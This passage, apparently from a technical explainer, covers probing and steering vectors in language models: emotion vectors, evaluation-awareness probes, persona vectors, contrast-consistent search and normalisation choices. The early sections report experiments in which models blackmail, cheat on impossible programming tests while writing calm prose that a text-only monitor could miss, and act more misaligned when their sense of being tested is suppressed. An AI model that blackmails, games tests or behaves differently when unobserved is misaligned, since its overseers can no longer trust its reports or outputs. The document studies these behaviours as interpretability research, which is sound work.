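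The "desperate" score before the reply was also higher on variants of the prompt that led to more blackmail. There were only six variants, with fifty attempts at each. All fifty attempts at a variant share the same text up to the reply, so they have the same score. The score can be used to rank the six variants by risk, but not to predict which attempts will end in blackmail.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when they subtracted the desperate vector at a strength of 0.1, and in about 70% when they added it. In one transcript with the vector added, the model cheated while writing calm, ordinary prose. A monitor that reads only the text could miss an influence that appears in the activations, but the transcript also raises the question of whether "desperate" is the right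 name for that influence.

### Why a high score does not show a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that their vectors track the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming words, whoever it belongs to. When a text describes one person as calm and another as upset, then later refers back to one of them, the score for that person's emotion rises again while the other score stays low. The model seems to retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant, without keeping it active at every token.

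The vectors also don't distinguish the assistant from anyone else. The researchers used dialogues in which both speakers had randomly assigned emotions, and computed one vector for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. For the same emotion, the two were nearly perpendicular. But the current speaker's vector was much the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant, and also when the researchers replaced those two labels with generic names. A high score for sadness on the assistant's words usually concerns the assistant only because the assistant is speaking, and if it is telling a story, the sadness may belong to a character.

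The researchers also looked directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues that each began with a description of a character's emotion, followed by one of five kinds of conversation. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on activations from the character's turns. There were 15 possible emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the 10% of dialogues held out for testing.

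| Kind of dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| The character hides it | 76.0% |
| The character discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The character writes a story | 76.0% |
| The character discusses other people | 82.6% |

These figures may not show that the emotion persists even when a character hides it or talks about something else. On natural documents, the classifier's directions gave very low scores, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Testing on a held-out 10% of those dialogues could not reveal this, because the held-out dialogues came from the same prompts and would have the same peculiarities.

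A lasting state may still exist in a form that these methods miss. It could be non-linear, or the model could store the information at earlier token positions and recall it through attention. To test for a lasting state, a researcher could follow an upsetting conversation with several pages of arithmetic, and a neutral conversation with the same pages. If the scores still differed during the arithmetic, that would be initial evidence. The difference would also have to appear in conversations unlike those used to find the direction. For a claim about the assistant, it would also have to be absent when the upset character is someone else.

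### Emotion or situation

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers another interpretation of the emotion vectors. The model may represent features of a situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action is reversible. Since people describe situations in emotional language, a vector computed from emotional stories would capture part of this information. The "desperate" vector would then mostly represent running out of options, and steering with it would work only to the extent that desperation and running out of options occur together.

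The sample stories in the emotion study show how this could happen. In the stories for "desperate", one man has lost his job and his wife, and another takes his belongings to a pawn shop because he can't pay the rent. In a story for "calm", a man whose surprise party has been cancelled returns contentedly to his reports. The stories for every emotion use the same 100 topics, but the topics don't determine how much trouble the characters are in. The Tylenol prompts have the same ambiguity, because a dose of 8,000 mg is both frightening and dangerous.

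Peiris argues that the situational reading better explains several results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Anthropic's system card. In one set of experiments, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions, and in another, the desperation score rose before the model cheated. Vectors for an emotion (paranoia) and a personality trait (perfectionism) both made the model more careful. The model's "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose when it presented an incorrect proof of an unprovable statement.

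The last example is weak because satisfaction depends on what someone believes they have achieved, and people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. Cheating in calm prose is also not strong evidence against desperation, which can affect a decision without affecting its wording. The situational reading can fit almost any result, as long as someone can describe the situation afterwards.

Still, Peiris proposes tests that could separate the two. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features and verbal descriptions of the activations to analyse two episodes in which the model concealed wrongdoing, but did not report emotion scores for them. If those scores are flat while concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of behaviour. Another test would check whether features related to cheating become active before the desperation score rises.

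A researcher could test more directly what the vector represents by writing some stories in which a character has run out of options but stays calm, and others in which a character has plenty of options but feels desperate. If the score is high for the first group and low for the second, the vector appears to track a lack of options rather than a feeling of desperation, and it should be renamed.

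### A noisy probe for evaluation awareness

The same problem affects concepts with more obvious safety uses. Developers want to know whether a model believes it is being tested, because it might then behave differently. Anthropic looked for this belief in safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, after removing transcripts whose scenario or instructions openly referred to evaluation or monitoring.

One of its methods took the difference in means between positive examples, which stated that the situation was a test, and negative examples, which described the same situation without that statement. The other used an activation verbaliser, which describes an activation in words. A language model then judged whether each description suggested awareness of a test.

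Anthropic found the difference-in-means probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgements based on the verbaliser. This may be because the positive examples contain an announcement of the test, and a direction found from them could represent that announcement. The filtered transcripts contain no announcement, so the probe would have to detect an unstated suspicion, which its examples never isolated. The weak correlation doesn't show which method is wrong, though, because nobody knows what the model represented in each transcript.

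Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, and presented four of them. In one, the model refuses to buy weapons-grade uranium for a user and discusses nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's descriptions refer to a safety evaluation. But agreement on selected cases is limited evidence. The four were among the top 5% of probe scores, and Anthropic found signs of awareness, stated or unstated, in 7.6% of turns. If the two methods were unrelated and the 5% applied to turns, both would flag about four turns in every thousand by chance.

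A check on ordinary use is more informative about the verbaliser. In 465 transcripts of real programming sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unstated awareness of being tested, so the method doesn't detect such awareness everywhere. Anthropic cautions that false detections could be more common in real high-stakes conversations, which resemble the safety tests more closely.

For steering, Anthropic computed three other vectors from matched prompts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting them from the activations of an early version of the model reduced its explicit references to being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. Control vectors from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station" had smaller or non-significant effects, so the change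 in behaviour was not just due to disturbing the activations. This evidence supports the steering vectors but does not show that the noisy probe detects the same thing.

### Persona vectors and the 53-trait audit

A persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for responses that express a character trait, such as flattery, and for responses that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for monitoring and control. Monitoring assumes that a high score indicates upcoming behaviour, so a score taken before the reply has to predict how strongly the reply expresses the trait.

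A score can correlate strongly with a behaviour just because both depend on the prompt. Suppose a researcher uses five system prompts, ranging from "never flatter the user" to "always flatter the user", and collects 20 replies to different questions under each. Both the score and the amount of flattery will probably rise from the first prompt to the last, which gives a high correlation across the 100 replies. If the correlation vanishes among the 20 replies under one prompt, the score reflects only the instruction and adds nothing to what the prompt already shows. The researcher should therefore report both the overall correlation and the correlation within each prompt.

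In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) examined persona vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model rated each trait in the responses from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called the rest intractable, including traits for which they could not compute a usable vector.

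| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| 17 for clinicians | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| 19 general | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| 8 for teachers | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| 9 for agents | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The audit measures the effects of steering, not how well scores predict behaviour, but it also affects how scores can be interpreted. A high score for a natural trait, such as being goal-oriented, may only mean that the model is behaving as usual. Steering can do little to validate the vector for such a trait, because a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points.

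Failing to find a direction also doesn't show that the model lacks one. The researchers could not compute an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the positive examples, so they computed one in a version that someone had fine-tuned to be less ethical and added that vector to the original model. The average rating for evil reached 61.6 at the best setting. In some replies, the model still refused after writing in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content.

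Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of the same length or vectors computed from shuffled labels. These controls matter because hallucination was among the traits that steering increased most in Qwen3-8B, and general damage to the model could also increase it. The same may be true of Raj's experiments, where steering in either direction increased hallucination.

It could also explain some of their results for pairs of traits. In 40 of the 171 pairs of general traits, adding both vectors at full strength reduced both traits by more than 20 points compared with steering for each alone. Both traits were steerable in all 40 pairs. The two vectors may interfere with each other, or their combined push may be too large. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b rated all the responses, including its own.

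### Controls and the explanations they rule out

Each of the usual controls addresses a different way of being wrong about a score.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen kinds of text | The direction detects a peculiarity of the example texts | It detects words that accompany the concept everywhere |
| Matched texts without the concept | The mention reading, in which the score follows words or topic | It represents a neighbouring concept |
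| Related concepts | The score reflects something broader, such as unpleasantness | The model may not use the information |
| Random directions | Any direction, or any push of the same size, would give the result | The direction may represent a confound |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure would give equally good results on meaningless labels | The direction may represent a confound |

Unseen texts have to differ in source and format from the examples, as the failure of the 15-emotion classifier shows. A similar check for steering is whether the vector also brings in unwanted content from the examples. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered with emotion vectors and asked "What just happened?", the model did not invent events from the stories.

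Matched texts should include some that mention the concept when it isn't relevant, such as a remark that "desperate" has nine letters. If these score as high as a plea for help, the score doesn't measure the concept's relevance. The Tylenol prompts test the same question by changing the relevance while keeping the words the same.

Comparison with related concepts is the control that most often changes what a direction is called. A "terrified" vector should score higher on frightening texts than on texts that are only sad, urgent or medical. Steering can also test whether a vector is specific to its concept. When the model completed "He feels", steering with each emotion vector made the matching word more likely and the others less likely. When it completed "I feel", the vectors also made related words more likely. The "desperate" vector, for example, made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous"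 more likely, so it may be safer to report a high score on that vector as distress than as desperation.

Random directions are a useful baseline for scores as well as for steering. With 64 activities, the correlation between a meaningless score and preference is typically within about 0.13 of zero, and the highest of 171 such correlations, if independent, would be about 0.34. The blissful vector's 0.71 is far above that. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, and if one of the main ones separates harmful from harmless activities, many arbitrary directions will partly align with it. The calculation doesn't account for this, so a researcher also has to score the same activities along random directions drawn to match how the activations vary, and check how high their correlations with preference are.

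Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, shows what score it can reach by chance. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 30 layers and reports the best accuracy on 100 test examples, half of which contain the concept. With shuffled labels, the best of 30 independent results would average about 60%, so 62% with the real labels would be unimpressive. For steering, a vector computed from shuffled labels is usually much shorter than the real one, so the researcher has to scale it to the same length for a fair comparison.

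A direction can pass the shuffled-label control even if it tracks something other than the concept. If every positive example is longer than every negative one, a probe may detect only length and still reach 100% on similar test examples. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with length, so accuracy falls to about 50%, as it would for a probe that had found the concept.

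## Which conclusions change with the normalisation

Most changes of zero point and scale don't affect the conclusion that angry texts score higher for anger than calm ones. But choosing different constants for anger and sadness can reverse the conclusion that a text is more angry than sad, because that conclusion compares scores along two directions.

### Shifts, scales and lengths

Centred projections, z-scores, min-max values and class-mean values all replace a score s with

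s′ = as + c,

where a is positive and every text gets the same a and c. For two texts i and j,

s′ᵢ − s′ⱼ = a(sᵢ − sⱼ),

so the text with the higher score keeps it. AUROC depends only on this order and can't change. In the standardised group difference d′, rescaling multiplies both the gap between the means and the standard deviation by a, which cancels, and the shift affects neither. The correlation with an outside variable y is the covariance of s and y divided by the product of their standard deviations, and a cancels there too.

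The shift c can change a score's sign, since s′ is positive only when s is above −c/a. It also changes ratios. Subtracting 1 from scores of 2 and 4 gives 1 and 3, so the larger score goes from twice the smaller one to three times it.

Each concept usually has its own a and c, so normalising can reverse the order of two concepts in one text. In the earlier example, a text had raw scores of 2.0 for fear and 3.0 for joy, but its z-scores against ordinary text were 2.0 for fear and 0.5 for joy. Each concept's AUROC and correlations stay the same. Rescaling the emotion scores of Sofroniew and colleagues could therefore change which emotion scores highest on a given activity, but it would not change which emotions correlate most closely with the model's preferences.

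Sums of scores also depend on the scales. If one text scores 3 for fear and 0 for joy, and another scores 0 for fear and 2 for joy, the first has the higher total, but halving the fear scores puts the second ahead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026) combined many linear probes into one score and tried rescaling each probe to a variance of one, so that the highest-variance probes would not dominate. This made the results worse on their test set of mathematics problems.

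Dividing each activation by its own length can change the AUROC, because each text's projection is divided by that text's length. Suppose two positive examples have projections of 5 and 6 and lengths of 10 and 12, while two negative examples have projections of 3 and 4 and lengths of 5. The AUROC of the projections is 1. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.5 for the positives and 0.6 and 0.8 for the negatives, so their AUROC is 0. In practice, lengths at the last prompt token rarely differ this much, except in models like Gemma-2-9B.

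| Conclusion | One shift for all scores | One positive scale for all scores | Separate constants for each concept | Percentiles | Dividing by each activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two texts for one concept; AUROC | Same | Same | Same | Same, apart from ties | Can change |
| Correlation with an outside variable | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Standardised group difference | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
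| Sign of a score | Can change | Same | Can change | No sign | Same, unless centring follows |
| Ratio of two scores | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Order of two concepts in one text | Same | Same | Can change | Can change | Same at one token, can change after pooling |

The last column has two exceptions. Dividing by a length, which is always positive, doesn't change a score's sign, and it doesn't change the order of concepts at one token because their scores are all divided by the same activation's length. Centring after the division can still change the sign. In the example, the average cosine is 0.6, so both positives end up below zero, although both had projections above the average of 4.5.

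### Contrast-consistent search

The table applies when both groups of texts are normalised with the same constants. Subtracting a separate mean from each group is usually a mistake, because it removes the average difference between them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does this deliberately, before finding a direction.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out from a model's activations whether a statement is true, without any labels. They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the difference due to the last word, they subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the mean "No" activation from every "No" activation.

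Suppose the first entry of an activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If the correct answer is yes for half the questions, the mean activation is (5, 0) after "Yes" and (−5, 0) after "No", and subtracting each group's mean from its activations leaves only the second entry. But if the correct answer is always yes, the means are (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them removes both entries. If the correct answer is yes for a share p of the questions, the variance left in the second entry is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for a balanced set and about 0.04 when p is 99%.

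CCS then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possible accuracies.

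CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Misleading examples in the prompt cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained above 80%.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve zero loss. Such a probe assigns p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to the rest. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it.

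Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that unsupervised training often picks out a feature other than the intended one. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On activations from Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods were no better than chance at detecting the sentiment of the reviews. Simple clustering separated the prompts by the added word, and so did CCS from many random starting points. A stated opinion from a character called Alice had a similar effect, though they note that the probe may detect only whether the word she used matches the word in the answer, rather than her opinion.

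"Banana" can mislead the method even though it appears in both versions of a question. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose a third entry is 1 for "Banana" with a positive answer and −1 for "Banana" with a negative one, and the reverse for "Shed". Its average over all positive answers is zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change it. It also takes opposite values in the two versions, as truth does.

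To address this, they normalise within clusters. They average the two activations for each question, which should cancel anything that differs between a true and a false answer, and cluster these averages. Within each cluster, they normalise the positive and negative versions separately. In a cluster of "Banana" questions, the third entry is 1 for every positive answer, so normalisation removes it but keeps truth, which still varies.

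| Test on Mistral-7B | Method | Usual normalisation | Within clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues used the clusters only to find the direction. They normalised the test texts in the usual way, because new texts may not belong to any of the clusters. The gain therefore comes from a better direction rather than a change in scoring. Small clusters are a risk because their questions may all have the same answer, and normalisation would then remove truth as well. The method allows clusters of five questions, and in a balanced dataset about one in sixteen of these would have the same answer to all five by chance.

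Normalising within clusters did not appreciably help in a later test by Canavan and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems with two proposed solutions and added a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. One possible reason normalising did not help is that the activations do not form clusters as they do for two fixed words, because the professor's answer is a different number each time.

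Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced training sets. CCS did much worse when every proposed solution was correct, as expected from the arithmetic above. When every solution was incorrect, it did at least as well as with a balanced set, a result that they describe as surprising and that does not follow from the arithmetic. In a separate task of recognising malicious computer commands, 99% or 100% of the commands in the training set were safe. The only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled, easy number comparisons, which reached 0.87 with the larger of two models.

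Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a problem in the loss itself. Removing its second term hurt accuracy more than removing the consistency term, and the reason was not only the uninformative answer of 0.5. The second term draws the probe towards directions along which activations vary a great deal. Along a direction with almost no variation, every pair looks consistent because every score is close to zero. Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to the variation along each direction. One version looks for the θ that minimises

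[variance of θ·(x⁺ + x⁻)] / [variance of θ·x],

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations of a pair and x runs over both. This has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. It also ranks all the other directions, which can reveal that a dataset contains more than one contrast. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the top direction was no better than chance at finding the right answer. The examples with the most extreme scores showed that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second direction found the right answer 70% of the time.

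Other work adds requirements that truth should satisfy. EleutherAI, a research group, rewards probes that give paraphrases the same score, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) checks whether CCS probes stay consistent when a statement is reworded with the opposite polarity. A probe for Alice's opinion could meet both requirements, because her opinions can be as consistent as the truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) replaces the probe with a search for labels that are coherent according to the model, but the search did no better than random guessing when the target was an arbitrary preference for poems containing the word "sun". Normalisation can remove a known distraction, but labelled examples are needed to find out what the remaining direction represents.

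### An audit of steerable concepts in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen showed in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026) how units of measurement that differ between models can produce a false trend. They studied 17 open-weight models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their main experiment tested whether concepts become easier to steer as models get larger, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

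The vector for each concept, such as Paris, was the mean activation on sentences about the concept minus the mean activation on neutral sentences. The uncorrected and corrected procedures used this vector differently.

| Step | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Difference in means at its original length | Scaled to length one |
| Strength | The same coefficient in every model | A fraction of the activation's length |
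| Layer and strength | Fixed in advance | Chosen on some concepts, tested on others |
| Effect | Probability of the target's first token | Log-probability of target words minus that of control words, such as Paris against Tokyo |
| Controls | None | The control's direction must reverse the effect, and random directions must not produce it |

With the uncorrected procedure, the effect of steering rose steadily with model size. But the added vector's relative strength varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across models, with no clear relation to size. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier steering studies had not claimed such a trend. They produced it themselves to show that a default procedure can lead to one.

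The uncorrected procedure has no pass rate because it lacks the controls that passing requires. The closest comparison is between two versions that both have the controls and comparable units. One uses a fixed layer and strength, and the other uses settings chosen on held-out concepts. The table gives the share of concepts that passed in each version.

| Model | Fixed: two-thirds of the way through, strength 1 | Chosen on held-out concepts |
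|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The pass rates in the right-hand column correspond to 17, 24, 19, 19 and 18 of 24 concepts. The layer used for the left-hand column was too early for all five models, so that column is not good evidence that steering fails in larger models. Steering worked best about 80% of the way through every model, so the layer affected these pass rates more than the strength did. The main search grid included no later layers, so the best layer may be later still.

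In the corrected analysis, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The interval includes zero but is too wide to show that size makes no difference. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out an increase of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

Wu and colleagues also tried to find out which correction removed the trend. They kept the corrected measure of the effect throughout and tested raw and relative strengths, each with fixed and held-out settings. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. They conclude that the false trend appeared only when raw units, the first-token measure and a fixed setting were combined, so correcting any one of them removes it.

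The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. All four combinations used the corrected measure, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a researcher keeps the first-token measure and corrects only the units or only the settings. Also, with raw units and fixed settings, the slope was 0.22, and its interval (−0.02 to 0.62) only just includes zero.

Passing also doesn't mean that steering is useful, because a model can assign higher probability to Paris words than to Tokyo words even when its output is only repetition. In sample texts from Llama-3.1-8B, adding the Paris vector at 0.2 of the activation's length moved a story to a Parisian street, but at 0.35 the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The weakest strength on the main grid was 0.25.

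In the five largest models, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters, the average effect was significantly positive, but the search grid used for them was too coarse to compare pass rates fairly. Storing the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model at lower precision made little difference.

The audit also covered three findings that resemble results from neuroscience, and only one held up without qualification:

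- **Number neurons.** All 17 models had neurons that respond to the size of a number. When Wu and colleagues selected neurons by linear correlation, all of them responded more (or less) steadily as numbers grew. A selection rule that allowed curves also found neurons that respond most to a middle value.
- **Language neurons.** Disabling neurons selected for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but the reverse held for English neurons in only five. With another way of ranking neurons, tested on nine models, each language showed the effect in seven.
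- **A world map.** In every model, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of cities they had not seen, explaining 43 to 68% of the variation.

Wu and colleagues say the map is stable because it involves no steering, no selection of neurons and no choice of strength. Training also fits the probe's scale to each model, so differences in activation length hardly matter.

### Comparing layers, models and checkpoints

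Each layer usually has its own direction as well as its own activations. Differences in raw scores between layers mostly reflect the greater length of later activations. Z-scores correct for this, but they give the reference set an average of zero at every layer, so they can't show whether fear generally increases with depth, though they can show the layers at which a particular text stands out. To find the layer that best separates frightening from calm texts, the researcher can compare AUROC or d′ on held-out texts.

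Two different models don't share coordinates, and often don't have the same number of them. To compare the models, a researcher has to recompute the direction in each from the same example texts and run the same reference texts through both. AUROC, d′ and correlations are then comparable, but average scores can't show, for example, that model B is more fearful than model A. The linear maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted between models can convert a direction from one model's coordinates to another's, but errors in the map then affect the score.

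Checkpoints are versions of one model saved at different points in training. They share coordinates, at least if training has not changed the model too much, so a researcher can either keep the old direction or compute a new one. A similar choice applies to the reference mean and spread, even when the reference texts stay the same.

| Direction | Reference mean and spread | What a higher score can show | What can mislead |
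|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The activations moved along the old direction | All texts may have moved |
| Old | New | The text stands out more along the old direction | The concept's direction may have changed |
| New | New | The text stands out more along the current direction | Movement shared by all texts disappears |
| New | Old | Nothing, because the score and the reference belong to different vectors | |

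Suppose neutral texts average 2 along the old direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and a set of test prompts averages 4. After more training, the averages are 5 and 7, with the same standard deviation. The test prompts' z-score rises from 2 to 5 with the old reference but stays at 2 with the new one. Training raised both averages by 3, so the gap between them didn't change. If the claim is about the test prompts in particular, the clearest summary is the change in the gap, (7 − 5) − (4 − 2) = 0.

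An old direction can also make a concept seem to weaken when it hasn't. If the concept's vector keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees, its projection onto the old direction halves and the score falls. To check for this, the researcher can compute a new direction at the new checkpoint and compare the AUROC of the two directions on labelled texts there. If the old direction still does about as well as the new one, it's best to keep using it, because any change in the score then comes from the activations. If it does much worse, the researcher has to switch to the new direction and stop comparing raw scores across that point. The cosine between the two directions also helps, but it needs a baseline, such as the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the examples at one checkpoint.

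A checkpoint's score depends on the texts as well as the direction. If each checkpoint writes its own transcripts, a higher "desperate" score for the new checkpoint may mean that it writes about more desperate situations, or that it represents the same situations differently. Running both sets of transcripts through both checkpoints can distinguish these explanations. If the new checkpoint's transcripts score higher in both, the writing has changed.

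### A sensitivity check

A researcher can test how far a conclusion depends on normalisation by repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices:

1. Before computing anything, state the claim as a sign and a ranking, such as "this transcript's fear score is above zero and higher than its joy score".
2. List the zero points, scales, reference sets and pooling methods that a critic could reasonably prefer.
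3. Compute the scores for every combination, and count combinations that give identical scores only once.
4. Report the share that keeps the sign and the share that keeps the ranking, both overall and for each option.

Suppose the scores in the earlier example, 2.0 for fear and 3.0 for joy, are means over tokens, and the same text's maximum scores are 6.0 for fear and 5.0 for joy. In ordinary texts, maximum scores average 4.5 for both fear and joy, with standard deviations of 2. In crisis conversations, they average 5.5 for fear and 4.0 for joy, with standard deviations of 1.5. A researcher can use either reference set and either kind of pooling, and can choose whether to subtract the reference mean and whether to divide by the reference standard deviation. These choices give 16 combinations, two of which are duplicates because the reference set has no effect if the researcher neither subtracts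 nor divides.

| Reference set | Combinations | Fear above zero | Fear above joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Crisis conversations | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 14 | 12 (86%) | 8 (57%) |

Fear ranks above joy in all six combinations of zero point, scale and pooling when the reference is ordinary text, but in only one when the reference is crisis conversations. The researcher can therefore claim that fear is more elevated than joy compared with ordinary text, but has to drop the claim that the transcript simply has more fear than joy. This breakdown is more useful than the overall figure of 57%, which is not the probability that the ranking is right and would change if the researcher added more options similar to the existing ones.
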